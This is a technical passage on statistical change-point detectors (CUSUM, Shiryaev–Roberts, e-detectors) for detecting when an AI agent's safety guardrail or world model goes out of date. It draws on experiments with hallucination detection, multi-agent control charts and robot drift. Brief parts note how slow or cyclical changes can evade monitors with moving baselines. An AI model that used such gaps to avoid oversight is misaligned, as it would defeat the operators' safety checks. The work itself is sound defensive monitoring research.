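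Even the cautious figure is less than a tenth of the 25,000 checks the requirement allows. In 29 minutes, a stale guardrail would let through an average of 0.06 extra dangerous actions. Allowing staff two more hours to respond brings the total to about 0.3, well below the limit of one. The operator could use the spare time to look for smaller changes. A rise from 5% to 5.8% would take about 25,000 checks to detect, so it is roughly the smallest change that CUSUM could catch in time.

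But the calculation is optimistic in other ways. It assumes that the operator learns immediately whether each forecast was right. If staff could check only one forecast in ten, the same 1,995 checks would take almost five hours. It also assumes that misses are independent, but a redesigned website is likely to cause many misses at once. And it requires knowing the stale guardrail's miss rate in advance, which is rarely possible.

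### The Shiryaev–Roberts detector

CUSUM considers only the starting point that fits the data best. The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point. It starts from R₀ = 0 and updates its total by the rule

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × likelihood ratio of observation t.

The detector raises an alarm when Rₜ reaches a threshold A. For the guardrail, it adds 1 to the total at each check, then multiplies the result by 1.6 after a miss or by 0.968 after a correct forecast.

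Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts independently developed the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in the 1960s. It is the limiting case of Shiryaev's formulation as the chance of a change at any given observation approaches zero. An operator can therefore use it without estimating how often changes happen.

The threshold is easy to set. While nothing has changed, the average likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the total grows by an average of 1 per observation. A detector with a threshold of 10 million therefore has a false-alarm interval of at least 10 million observations. A CUSUM threshold of ln(10 million), or 16.1, gives the same guarantee, but for small changes the actual interval is far longer than required, which delays detection unnecessarily.

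Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011) explain in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* that Shiryaev–Roberts is the better choice when the operator restarts the detector after every false alarm and the real change comes only after many of them. Under these conditions, it has the shortest average delay of any detector with the same false-alarm interval. They suggest that this fits detecting attacks on computer networks, where a security team may accept frequent false alarms to catch a rare intrusion quickly.

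The guardrail is a less obvious candidate. With two changes a year, only about two false alarms precede each change. The change may also depend on earlier observations, and CUSUM is the optimal detector in that case. CUSUM also estimates the change point without extra computation.

Researchers have adapted Shiryaev–Roberts to Pollak's criterion by changing its starting value. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985), Pollak introduced a version that starts the total from a random value, chosen so that the average delay is the same for every change point. Tajer found that near-optimal detectors for this criterion follow almost the same rule, but the number added at each step and the threshold can vary over time.

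The gain from this extra flexibility varies. Tajer gives an example with yes-or-no observations in which the probability of a "yes" rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If the false-alarm interval is only two observations, the best possible delay is 1.5 observations, while every detector in the standard Shiryaev–Roberts family needs at least 2. In a test with normally distributed data and an interval of 10 observations, the new method improved on the best-tuned Shiryaev–Roberts detector by at most about 2%. No operator would accept false alarms that often, and at an interval of 10 million checks, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts will probably matter less than the quality of the evidence they add up.

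### What a wrong score costs

CUSUM can add up a score other than the log-likelihood ratio, as long as that score is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. Itkin shows how much delay an imperfect score adds.

Suppose that the threshold is h and that the score averages δ per observation after the change. The total then takes about h/δ observations to reach the threshold. Before the change, the false-alarm interval grows roughly as e^(ωh), where ω is the positive number that makes the average of e^(ω × score) equal to 1. In effect, ω converts the score into units of evidence. A false-alarm interval of γ therefore requires a threshold of about ln(γ)/ω, which gives

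delay ≈ ln(γ) ÷ (ω × δ).

The product ω × δ is the information the score captures per observation. It cannot exceed the KL divergence, and it equals it only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, possibly rescaled or shifted by a constant. A score that captures half the available information doubles the delay.

The guardrail's CUSUM loses information in this way if the operator expects the wrong change. Suppose the detector is set up for a miss rate of 8%, but the rate rises to 20%. The total then climbs by 0.068 per check, while a score designed for 20% would add 0.140. Detection takes about 236 checks instead of 115, but that is still less than four minutes.

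The opposite mistake, designing for too large a change, is much worse. A detector designed for a 20% miss rate adds 1.386 for each miss and subtracts 0.172 for each correct forecast. If the miss rate rises only to 8%, the total falls by an average of 0.047 per check, so the detector raises an alarm only after an unusual run of misses. When the size of the change is uncertain, designing the score for the smallest change that matters is therefore safer.

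Some observations, such as screenshots or internal activations, are too complex for anyone to write down their distributions. A neural network can instead learn the score from examples. Developers train it to distinguish observations made before the change from those made after it, using cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. Itkin relies on a 2022 result by Tingnan Gong and colleagues that the log-likelihood ratio is the score that minimizes this loss. With enough data and a flexible enough network, a learned score could therefore bring CUSUM close to the bound.

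### How far a learned detector fell short

Itkin tested this idea in June 2026 on hallucinations, trying to detect when a language model starts making things up partway through a single answer. The experiment did not involve a stale monitor, but it is useful here because it used real text to compare learned detectors with the theoretical bound.

The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set contained 2,700 answers, of which 943 had at least one hallucination. The change point was the first hallucinated token. The detectors received 33 measurements for every token, including the probabilities the language model assigned to its words and an estimate of whether the source text supported them. Itkin set the detectors' thresholds for a false-alarm interval of 100 tokens.

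Itkin estimated the KL divergence of the measurements at about 3.5 per token. Dividing ln(100) (4.6) by 3.5 gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, and none of the detectors came close to that. In the table, a recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM assuming normal distributions | About 41 tokens | Not reported |
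| Linear model scoring each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees scoring each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network without CUSUM | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Even when the two fastest detectors caught the onset of a hallucination, they took about nine or ten times the theoretical minimum delay. Hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average, so a typical passage would be ending when the alarm came. According to Itkin's summary, every detector caught less than a third of onsets, but the decision trees caught 40%.

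The average delay of 56 to 66 tokens that includes missed onsets counts each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer. An onset also counts as missed if the alarm came before the hallucination began. Such early alarms are probably common, because the answers average about 120 tokens and the detectors raise a false alarm every 100 tokens.

Most of the shortfall came from the score. The recurrent network captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of information available per token. By the formula for imperfect scores, that alone raises the expected delay 4.5-fold, from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the formula, which assumes independent scores and a long wait before the alarm. The scores for neighbouring tokens were strongly correlated, and the alarm usually came before the correlation had faded.

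The improvement over the linear model also came mainly from better scores. Replacing the linear model with decision trees saved 12.9 tokens, and adding up the trees' scores with CUSUM saved another 4.5. Switching from the trees to the recurrent network saved a further 1.9 tokens, which could be chance. An operator with a weak staleness score should therefore improve the score before trying a more elaborate way to add it up.

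Improving the score proved difficult. Multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the delay, because the threshold changes in proportion. A more flexible recalibration raised the realized information by only 12%. In another test, Itkin had the language model answer each question five more times and measured how far the new answers contradicted the original. This added information to the measurements, but the retrained detector was no faster. Itkin's explanation is that the measurements have similar averages for accurate and hallucinated text and differ mostly in how widely they vary, which a sum of simple scores largely misses.

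The size of the gap is uncertain. Another way of estimating the KL divergence gives 2.8 and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens. The bound is also least accurate for short false-alarm intervals, and 100 tokens is very short compared with the guardrail's 10 million checks. The exact ratio between the measured delay and the bound is therefore less certain than the finding that the learned score lost most of the available information.

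A stale guardrail should be easier to detect than a hallucinated passage in one respect, because it stays stale until someone updates it, while the passage ends after a few words. The evidence keeps accumulating, so even a weak score will eventually trigger the alarm if it rises on average after the change. In the guardrail example, a score that captured only 1/4.5 of the available information would lengthen the delay from 1,995 checks to about 9,000, or a little over two hours, which is still within the six-hour limit.

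However, such a score may be harder to learn for staleness than for hallucinations. Itkin's training data contained about two million labelled tokens, including many examples of hallucination. A guardrail that goes stale twice a year provides only two examples a year, and the next change may not resemble either of them.

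## Detectors for changes of unknown size, and how to calibrate them

The guardrail's CUSUM detector requires a guess at the miss rate after a change. Several other detectors don't, and they add little delay for a simple signal like this one. Errors in the pre-change miss rate cause more harm than errors in that guess, so most of the effort goes into describing normal behaviour correctly.

### Estimating the change while looking for it

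The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) detector considers every possible starting point for the change. For each one, it finds the new distribution that best fits the observations since then. Its statistic at time t is

Gₜ = the maximum, over all k < t and all θ, of the sum of ln[f(xₛ; θ) / f₀(xₛ)] for s = k+1 to t,

where f₀ is the old distribution and θ stands for whatever is unknown about the new one. For the guardrail, θ is the stale miss rate, and its best-fitting value is the share of forecasts that missed since k. A stretch of 2,000 forecasts with 160 misses gives about 16 units of evidence, and so does a stretch of 115 forecasts with 23 misses. One detector therefore catches both small and large rises.

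This flexibility has two drawbacks. Fitting θ to the data also fits some of the noise, so the threshold must be higher than CUSUM's. And the GLR has no simple updating rule, so the computation grows with every observation. After 100 days, each new forecast would require a search through ten million starting points. A window-limited GLR searches only the most recent ones, but the window must be at least as long as the detection delay. For the guardrail, that means about 2,000 forecasts to catch a rise to 8% and 16,000 to catch a rise to 6%.

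Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, propose a cheaper method. Their detector estimates θ from the previous w observations and inserts the estimate into the ordinary CUSUM rule:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁) + ln[f(xₜ; estimate from the previous w observations) / f₀(xₜ)].

It needs only one estimate per observation, and the window can be much shorter than the detection delay. The estimate must leave out the newest observation, since otherwise the detector would score each observation against a distribution already fitted to it. *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation* (Lee and Xie, 2026) proves that, with the newest observation left out, a threshold of b gives a false-alarm interval of at least w + eᵇ.

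They also show that estimating the new distribution loses information. The average loss per observation is the average KL divergence between the true new distribution and the estimated one. For a single unknown rate estimated from a window of w observations, this is roughly 1/(2w). With a window of 400 forecasts, the guardrail would lose about 15% of its 0.0081 units of information per check. This loss and the time it takes to fill the window with stale forecasts raise the delay from 1,995 checks to about 2,800, or 41 minutes.

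### Preparing for several possible changes

The guardrail's CUSUM is already designed for the smallest change that matters, which statisticians call the least favourable change because it is the hardest to detect. This design needs no extra computation, and it raises fewer false alarms if the fresh miss rate is below 5%. But it is slower than necessary to detect large changes, and unreliable for changes smaller than the one it was designed for.

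A mixture instead runs one detector for each of several candidate changes and averages their statistics. With K equally weighted candidates, the statistic for the right one has to reach K times the usual threshold on its own, which takes ln(K) more units of evidence. For five candidates, that is 1.6 units on top of 16.1. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, note that running separate CUSUMs side by side takes the same extra evidence, because each needs a threshold set for a false-alarm interval K times as long.

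The table gives approximate delays in checks for the guardrail. The mixture's candidates are miss rates of 6%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%.

| Stale miss rate | CUSUM designed for that rate | CUSUM designed for 8% | Mixture of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16,200 | Unreliable | 17,900 |
| 8% | 1,995 | 1,995 | 2,190 |
| 12% | 430 | 570 | 470 |
| 20% | 115 | 236 | 127 |

The mixture is at most about 10% slower than a detector given the true rate in advance, so it is probably the best choice for a signal with one unknown rate.

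Not knowing what a change will look like delays detection more when more parameters are unknown. Lee and Xie simulated counts whose average depends on other measurements, then changed one or two parameters of that relation. All detectors raised a false alarm about once every 1,000 observations. The moving average in the last column gives more weight to recent observations.

| Unknown parameters | KL divergence | CUSUM that knows the change | Window-limited CUSUM | Mixture (Shiryaev–Roberts) | Parallel CUSUMs | Moving average |
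|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 114 | 155 | 162 | 173 | 195 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 44 | 49 | 59 | 56 | 58 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 113 | 205 | 192 | 199 | 256 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 44 | 60 | 65 | 63 | 71 |

With one unknown parameter and a fairly clear change, the window-limited CUSUM was 12% slower than a detector set to the true change. With two unknown parameters and a weak change, it was 81% slower. The mixture was slightly faster in that case, but it needed 112 candidates to cover two parameters, compared with 12 for one. In a separate test with a longer window, Lee and Xie raised the number of parameters from 20 to 400 while keeping the KL divergence at 0.08, and the delay grew from 50 observations to 178. An operator who monitors hundreds of internal activations should therefore expect much longer delays than they would predict from the KL divergence alone.

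### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

All of these detectors need a formula for the distribution of normal observations. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, remove this requirement by treating evidence as the winnings of a gambler. Before every observation, the gambler stakes one new unit of money on a change starting there, and leaves all earlier stakes in play. The observation then multiplies every stake by a factor L, so the gambler's total follows the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, with L in place of the likelihood ratio:

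Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

The bet is fair if, while nothing has changed, L averages at most 1 whatever happened earlier. With fair bets, the gambler cannot on average hold more than the one unit per observation he has put in. A threshold of 10 million therefore still guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 10 million observations. An e-detector is any non-negative statistic that obeys the same limit. While nothing has changed, its average value when someone stops watching is at most the average number of observations so far, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

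For the guardrail, a suitable bet is L = 1 + λ(X − 0.05), where X is 1 for a miss and 0 for a correct forecast. With λ = 0.63, this gives the same alarms as the guardrail's Shiryaev–Roberts detector, but the guarantee now holds even if the miss rate varies from hour to hour, as long as the chance of a miss never exceeds 5% while the guardrail is fresh. It also holds if X is a graded error between 0 and 1 with an unknown distribution.

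Shin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average delay when the observations after the change are independent and follow a single distribution. For a rise to 8%, the limit is about 2,280 checks, or 33 minutes.

To illustrate the method, they looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game is decided by more than 80 points. Before the change, the team's average score difference was at most −1, and they wanted to detect a rise above +1. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, just after the star player LeBron James returned.

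A mixture keeps the guarantee because an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. Taking the largest of several e-detectors generally loses the guarantee, and the GLR needs a higher threshold for the same reason. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, the number of candidates a mixture needs depends on the threshold and on how far apart the old and new distributions are.

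If the gambler's stakes add up to at most one unit over all time, the detector gives a stricter guarantee by limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Kurečka and colleagues' monitor gives this guarantee. But Shin and colleagues point out that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so limiting the frequency of false alarms seems more practical for a guardrail meant to run for years.

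The guarantee still depends on the bets being fair. If several agents try the same broken page, one miss makes the next more likely. The chance of a miss then rises above 5% for a while, even if its long-run average is 5%, so the gambler can profit without any lasting change.

### Betting on text and images

Some signals can change in too many ways for anyone to choose a bet in advance. The AI-written notes that a hospital monitors, for example, could change in length, accuracy, structure or tone. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the detector learn what to bet on as data arrive.

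At each step, the detector estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish later items from earlier ones. It then scores the next item with the classifier and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, usually 30 items known to come from before the change. If the new item scores 0.8 and the calibration items average 0.4, the return is 0.4. The detector bets half its running total, so the total grows by half of 0.4, or 20%. The classifier must be fixed before the new item arrives and must never be trained on the calibration items.

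Zhou and colleagues compared several versions. One classified embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Another had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose yes-or-no questions about the items and then answer them. An ensemble averaged the two. The tests used three kinds of data:

- **Restaurant reviews.** The share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions was fastest, and only slightly slower than a detector that knew the direction of the change.
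- **Bird photographs.** The share showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one test, and the share showing white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in another. The ensemble was fastest in both.
- **Clinical notes.** An AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, drafted notes that doctors then corrected. The vendor updated its model in February 2026 without giving details. Here the ensemble and the embeddings were fastest, probably because the update changed the overall structure of the notes.

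Every learning detector beat the fixed-direction detectors on both the reviews and the clinical notes. On the reviews, the fixed-direction detectors included one based on a correct verbal description of the change, so knowing what will change is evidently not enough if the description translates poorly into embeddings.

The questions also helped staff understand an alarm. One question was whether the scribe's draft contained irrelevant non-clinical information, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 93% to 60%. Many doctors considered the update an improvement, so the detector had found a real but harmless change.

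The false-alarm guarantee is exact only for an infinitely large calibration set. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 calibration items, false alarms were at least as rare as intended in nearly every setting, except when the smallest set was combined with the longest interval, 10,000 observations. The guardrail's interval is a thousand times longer, so 30 items may not be enough. The version with questions had a median cost of $13.59 for a stream of 250 clinical notes, which would be far too expensive for 100,000 checks a day. That version also requires the language model that answers the questions to stay the same, because the staleness detector can itself go out of date if the provider silently updates the model.

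### Slow and very small changes

The delays so far assume a sudden change. For a steady rise, Darabi and colleagues derive the approximation

delay ≈ Rδ/(2Δ) + √(2Rh/Δ),

where R is the length of the rise, Δ its final size, δ the size the detector expects and h the threshold. This version of CUSUM adds up the excess of each measurement over its normal average, minus δ/2. The first term is the time until the shift exceeds δ/2, because until then the total tends to fall. The second is the time the total then takes to reach the threshold. In simulations of gradual changes in a radio channel, the measured delays were 70% to 94% of the predicted ones.

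Suppose the guardrail's miss rate climbs from 5% to 8% over 30 days. The statistic of a CUSUM designed for 8% does not drift upward on average until the rate passes 6.4%, which takes 14 days. The alarm comes within another day, but by then about 11 extra dangerous actions have got through, compared with the operator's limit of one. A CUSUM designed for 6% would raise the alarm after about six days, with about two extra dangerous actions. The smallest change worth detecting therefore has to be set lower if changes are likely to be slow.

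Very small shifts are hard to detect even when they happen suddenly. Their KL divergence shrinks with the square of their size, so each halving of the shift quadruples the delay and doubles the total harm before the alarm. By the first-order formula, the guardrail's detector would take 15 days to find a rise of 0.1 percentage points, and about 1.5 extra dangerous actions would get through before then. It would take more than four years to find a rise of 0.01 points. The detector would raise about 15 false alarms in that time, so the operator could learn almost nothing about the shift from an alarm.

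A better detector can't avoid this, because the lower bound on delay applies to every detector. Periodic re-verification, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, also needs many checked forecasts, about 190,000 even for a standard error of 0.05 points.

### Choosing the baseline

A detector's false-alarm interval is very sensitive to errors in the baseline, its description of normal behaviour. Suppose the operator sets the threshold for one false alarm every 100 days at a miss rate of 5%. If the fresh guardrail's true miss rate is 5.2%, false alarms come roughly every 25 days, and at 5.5% they come roughly every four days. An estimate from 10,000 forecasts, a few hours of data, has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, which is too large. A full day of data reduces the error to 0.07 points, but only if the forecasts are independent and the day is typical.

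Normal behaviour can also differ from one run of a system to the next. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) tested whether changes in a language model's internal representations reveal damage during further training. Wang did three training runs with different random seeds and split each after 300 steps into one healthy branch and three damaged ones. Wang measured five statistics every 10 steps and ran CUSUM on each in both directions, because damage does not always move them the same way. For instance, training repeatedly on the same eight examples raised a statistic called RankMe, although practitioners usually treat a fall as the warning sign.

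Wang set the thresholds using two healthy branches and tested them on the third, then repeated this for each combination. The detectors found all the damage within 60 steps, but they also raised a false alarm on the healthy test branch every time, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations.

This happened because healthy runs differed from each other by more than the noise within any one run. One run had a RankMe value of 814.2, while the other two had 812.9 and 813.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. An offset of 2.4 standard deviations adds about 1.9 to the CUSUM total at every measurement, after subtracting the detector's allowance of 0.5, so the total passes 12 after six or seven measurements. This fits the false alarm at step 60. Measuring each run relative to its own starting value removed that false alarm, but the other two runs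 still triggered alarms.

A high threshold therefore doesn't protect against a constant offset, because CUSUM keeps adding the offset up. An operator whose guardrail serves many customers should include many of them in the baseline or calibrate separately for each, because even a hundred days of data from one customer don't show how the others behave.

### Baselines that move

When normal behaviour changes over time, operators may recompute the baseline from recent data. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied the risk of this. They simulated five AI agents that answered questions and learned from each other. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so even healthy agents had to change.

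A control chart with fixed limits raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A chart that recalculated its limits from the previous 200 steps mostly avoided them. One agent was then made to give a fixed, useless answer to some questions. The recalculating chart detected this when the agent's rate of bad answers rose to 75% within 10 steps. When the rise took 800 steps, however, the limits shifted with the agents' behaviour, and the measurements mostly stayed within them. The other agents' accuracy declined and did not recover.

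Helm and colleagues prove that a chart of this kind can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until the window has filled with data from after the shift. From then on, it raises alarms no more often than before the shift. CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, although it keeps the evidence it accumulated while the window was filling. Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker. Their proofs assume that normal measurements are independent and follow a fixed distribution, an assumption that did not hold even in their simulation.

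The guardrail's operator has an advantage here because a forecast is either right or wrong, whereas a summary of agents' behaviour has no correct value, and because the operator has already stated what share of misses is acceptable. The safest choice is to keep that share fixed at 5% and change it only after someone has retested the guardrail. If it updated automatically, it could rise as the guardrail gradually went out of date, and the extra misses would be treated as normal.

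### Cycles and clusters

A detector also needs to account for known cycles in the miss rate. Suppose the fresh guardrail misses 4.5% of forecasts on weekdays and 6.25% at weekends, when people use different websites. The weekly average is 5%, but a detector with a fixed 5% baseline would raise a false alarm about every three hours throughout the weekend. The operator can avoid this by comparing each forecast's result with the normal miss rate for that time of the week. Darabi and colleagues similarly keep a separate baseline for each level of radio noise.

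Finer divisions need more data. With a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week, eight weeks of data give each baseline about 33,000 forecasts and a standard error of 0.12 points. Two baselines, one for weekdays and one for weekends, may therefore work better, but the stated limit of 5% would then have to apply to the weekly average instead of every hour.

Clusters of misses cause even more false alarms. If misses come in groups of five, because several agents meet the same broken page, the total fluctuates far more than it would if forecasts were independent, as the formula assumes. A threshold meant to give one false alarm every 100 days would then give one about every hour. The simplest remedy is to group forecasts into batches long enough to be nearly independent of each other, and to calibrate on the batches. Alternatively, the operator can raise the threshold about fivefold.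 Detection would then take about 10,000 checks instead of 1,995, which is still only two and a half hours.

### Setting the threshold and testing it

To set the threshold, the operator can cut the baseline record into blocks, such as whole weeks, and join randomly chosen blocks into long artificial streams. Using whole blocks preserves the record's cycles and clusters. The operator then runs the detector on many such streams and raises the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. But resampling cannot produce a day worse than any in the record, so a short record makes the threshold too low.

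Darabi and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their detector monitors an AI model that estimates how a radio channel distorts signals. It hides some known reference signals from the model, has the model reconstruct them, and applies CUSUM to the error. They set the threshold at ln(required interval)/ω, where ω converts the score into units of evidence, as in Itkin's formula. They first calculated ω from a formula that assumes very large errors are rare.

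With 100 calibration measurements, the detector met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 simulated cases. It met the target in all 45 cases with the most radio noise but in only 26 of the 45 with the least. When radio noise was lowest, nearly all the variation came from the model's own errors, and large errors were more common than the formula assumed. In the worst case, false alarms came five times as often as intended. In one of the five runs, the normal average estimated from the short calibration period was also too low.

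They then estimated ω from the recorded errors, using resampling to allow for uncertainty about the largest ones. This raised the number of successes to 128. Doubling the calibration data to 200 measurements raised it to 135, compared with 123 for the original formula with as much data. The safer thresholds increased the typical delay by about 22%. That seems a reasonable trade-off, but the longest interval they tested was only 200 measurements, and extreme errors matter more over longer intervals.

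The last step is to test the detector on normal data not used for calibration. Wang's experiment shows why two calibration runs cannot replace this test. Wang allowed each of the ten detectors a false-alarm probability of 0.5%, but with two runs the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In a simulation with 12 independent signals, Wang chose thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration runs. On new data, individual signals gave false alarms in 4% to 58% of runs, and 98.5% of runs had a false alarm from at least one signal.

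To test the guardrail's detector without waiting years, the operator can temporarily lower the threshold so that it should produce one false alarm a day, then replay 60 days of new data. About 60 alarms would support the calibration. A true miss rate of 5.2% would produce about 120 alarms, and 5.5% would produce about 310. This test reveals errors in the baseline quickly, but it can't rule out a rare cluster of misses large enough to reach the full threshold.

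## Using the world model's own prediction errors as the signal

The guardrail's detector counts wrong forecasts, which are the most direct evidence that a world model has gone out of date. Most experiments with this signal use robots, whose world models forecast numbers such as joint angles and speeds. Each error therefore has a size, and how an operator measures and averages the errors affects which changes the detector can find.

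### From forecast to alarm

At each step, the world model takes the current state and the chosen action and forecasts what comes next. When the outcome arrives, the monitor compares the two. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, averaged the differences over a forecast of n = 16 steps:

eₜ = (1/n) × the sum of |forecast for step t+i − observation at step t+i| for i = 1 to n.

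A longer forecast gives small discrepancies time to grow, but its full error can't be measured until the last forecast step has happened.

To tell whether an error of 0.5 is unusual, the operator records errors while the world model is known to be accurate and calculates their average m and standard deviation s. The operator then converts each new error e into a standardised error, z = (e − m)/s. The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single z passes a limit, while CUSUM adds up the z values after subtracting a small allowance from each. Even if the errors are independent and normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations in either direction on a single z gives a false alarm about once every 370 observations, or about 270 times a day at the guardrail's 100,000 daily checks.

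A guardrail such as SafePred forecasts in words, so a person or another model has to judge whether each forecast came true. Forecasts about blocked actions can't be checked, because nobody sees what those actions would have done.

### Sudden changes

Domberg and Schildbach used DreamerV3, a learning algorithm that trains a world model and uses it to train a controller. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running and abruptly changed the robot or its surroundings.

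| Simulated test | Change | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking figure | Gravity rises by 50% | 2 or less | Rises with each fall |
| Arm holding a ball | Gear ratio of the elbow triples | About 0.4 | About 1.0 |
| Quadcopter | Brief push | Below 0.25 | Peaks above 0.5 |

They also hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked and then returned to its earlier level, because the blow had not permanently changed the drone or its surroundings. A staleness detector should ignore such spikes, which is one reason to add up evidence over time.

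The robot arm test shows why a single baseline can fail. The error peaked at about 1.5 during a normal pick-up of the ball, which is higher than the 1.0 it reached after the elbow fault. Any fixed limit low enough to catch the fault would also have raised an alarm during the normal pick-up. Separate baselines for picking up and holding would avoid this. Domberg and Schildbach report no false-alarm rates or detection delays, so their tests show that sudden changes affect the errors, but not how quickly a well-calibrated detector would detect them.

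Some changes barely showed in the average error even though the errors for individual measurements clearly rose. In a follow-up paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a model car. The car began to slip and spin in corners, and its reward, the score it had learned to maximize, fell by about 20%. The average forecast error barely moved, although the error for the car's turning speed peaked. Watching each measurement separately would have revealed the problem, but each detector would need a higher threshold, as with any set of parallel detectors.

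Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid setting a threshold by hand. Their world model forecasts an internal description of the next image from its memory of earlier ones, then revises the description once the image arrives. The KL divergence between the two versions measures the surprise. At the same moment, the method calculates how much worse the model would have done with a blank memory. It raises an alarm if

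surprise with memory > surprise with a blank memory − loss from interpreting the image with a blank memory.

In normal operation, memory improves the model's predictions and the surprise stays below this limit. After a change, memory can make the predictions worse, so the surprise grows and the limit may shrink.

The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every environment tested. Detection was almost immediate when the cars in a video game became invisible, but took about 53 steps when a boxer in another game could use only one arm. If the 1% applies to each observation, the guardrail could still raise up to 1,000 false alarms a day.

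The method also raised alarms about things that had not changed. One agent had learned to cross a room only from left to right, so it had never seen the back of the door, and the detector treated that view as new. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 49% to 91%. A gap in the training data can therefore cause a large error, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign that the world has changed.

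### Drift in four simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied sensor readings that gradually drift from the true values. The experiments used four simulated robots: the running HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, Hong trained a small, a medium and a large neural network to predict the next state, and used the squared prediction error as the signal.

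Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 supplied the baseline. From step 300, Hong added a growing offset to the velocity readings, equal to ε × t after t steps of drift. The intensity ε took 16 values from 0.0001 to 0.5, and Hong ran 80 episodes for each combination of settings.

Hong compared three families of detectors. The z-score detectors smoothed the errors and raised an alarm when the standardised result stayed high for several steps. The variance detectors flagged unusually large fluctuations over 50 steps. The percentile detectors compared recent errors with the highest 1% or 5% of baseline errors, without smoothing.

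For every robot and every family, the share of episodes with an alarm rose steeply once the drift rate passed a threshold. For the z-score detectors, this threshold depended on their settings, and the table gives the range.

| Robot | Normal squared error | Drift rate ε at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
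| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |

Accurate forecasts did not guarantee early detection. Hopper's world model had the smallest error under normal conditions, but drift had to be fastest there to be detected. Hong attributes the differences between robots to how strongly each one's forecast errors respond to drift. Hopper also tends to fall early, which leaves less time for the offset to grow.

The length of the episodes is a simpler explanation for much of the threshold than Hong's, which is that slower drift is absorbed as normal variation. If a detector notices an offset once it reaches some size D, steady drift at rate ε reaches that size after D/ε steps. With 700 steps after onset, the detector succeeds only if ε is above D/700. In an episode with twice as many steps after onset, the threshold would be about half as high. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a drift rate below which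 a detector with a fixed baseline would never notice the drift.

The size of the world model made almost no difference to detection. For HalfCheetah, the normal error fell from 0.254 with the small network to 0.145 with the large one, but the detection curves hardly changed. Hong's explanation is that standardising divides the error by its normal spread, which is smaller for a better model. This explains the result only if the extra error caused by drift shrinks in the same proportion. If drift added the same amount to both models' errors, it would be easier to detect with the better model. Still, the result suggests that a larger world model may not make staleness easier to detect.

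### The test of cyclical drift

Hong also tried a sinusoidal offset, ε × sin(2πt/100), which repeats every 100 steps. None of the detectors responded to it, even at the highest intensity. Hong concludes that forecast errors contain no information about this kind of drift, and that attackers could exploit this.

The comparison with steady drift is unfair because steady drift grows much larger than the swinging offset. At ε = 0.01, steady drift reaches an offset of 7 by the end of an episode, while the swinging offset never exceeds 0.01. Hong reports that, at this setting, the error signal's power was 201.6 times its normal level under steady drift and 0.8 times under the swinging offset. A disturbance up to 700 times smaller would be hard to detect whatever its shape. To match the steady drift's average squared offset, the swinging offset would need an intensity of about 5.7, more than 11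 times the highest value tested.

Size may not explain everything, however. In HalfCheetah, the most sensitive settings caught steady drift that reached only about 0.2, yet none of the detectors caught a swing of 0.5. According to Hong, the positive and negative halves of each swing cancel. They would cancel in an average of signed errors, but the signal here is the squared error. If the normal error is e and the disturbance adds u, the squared error becomes

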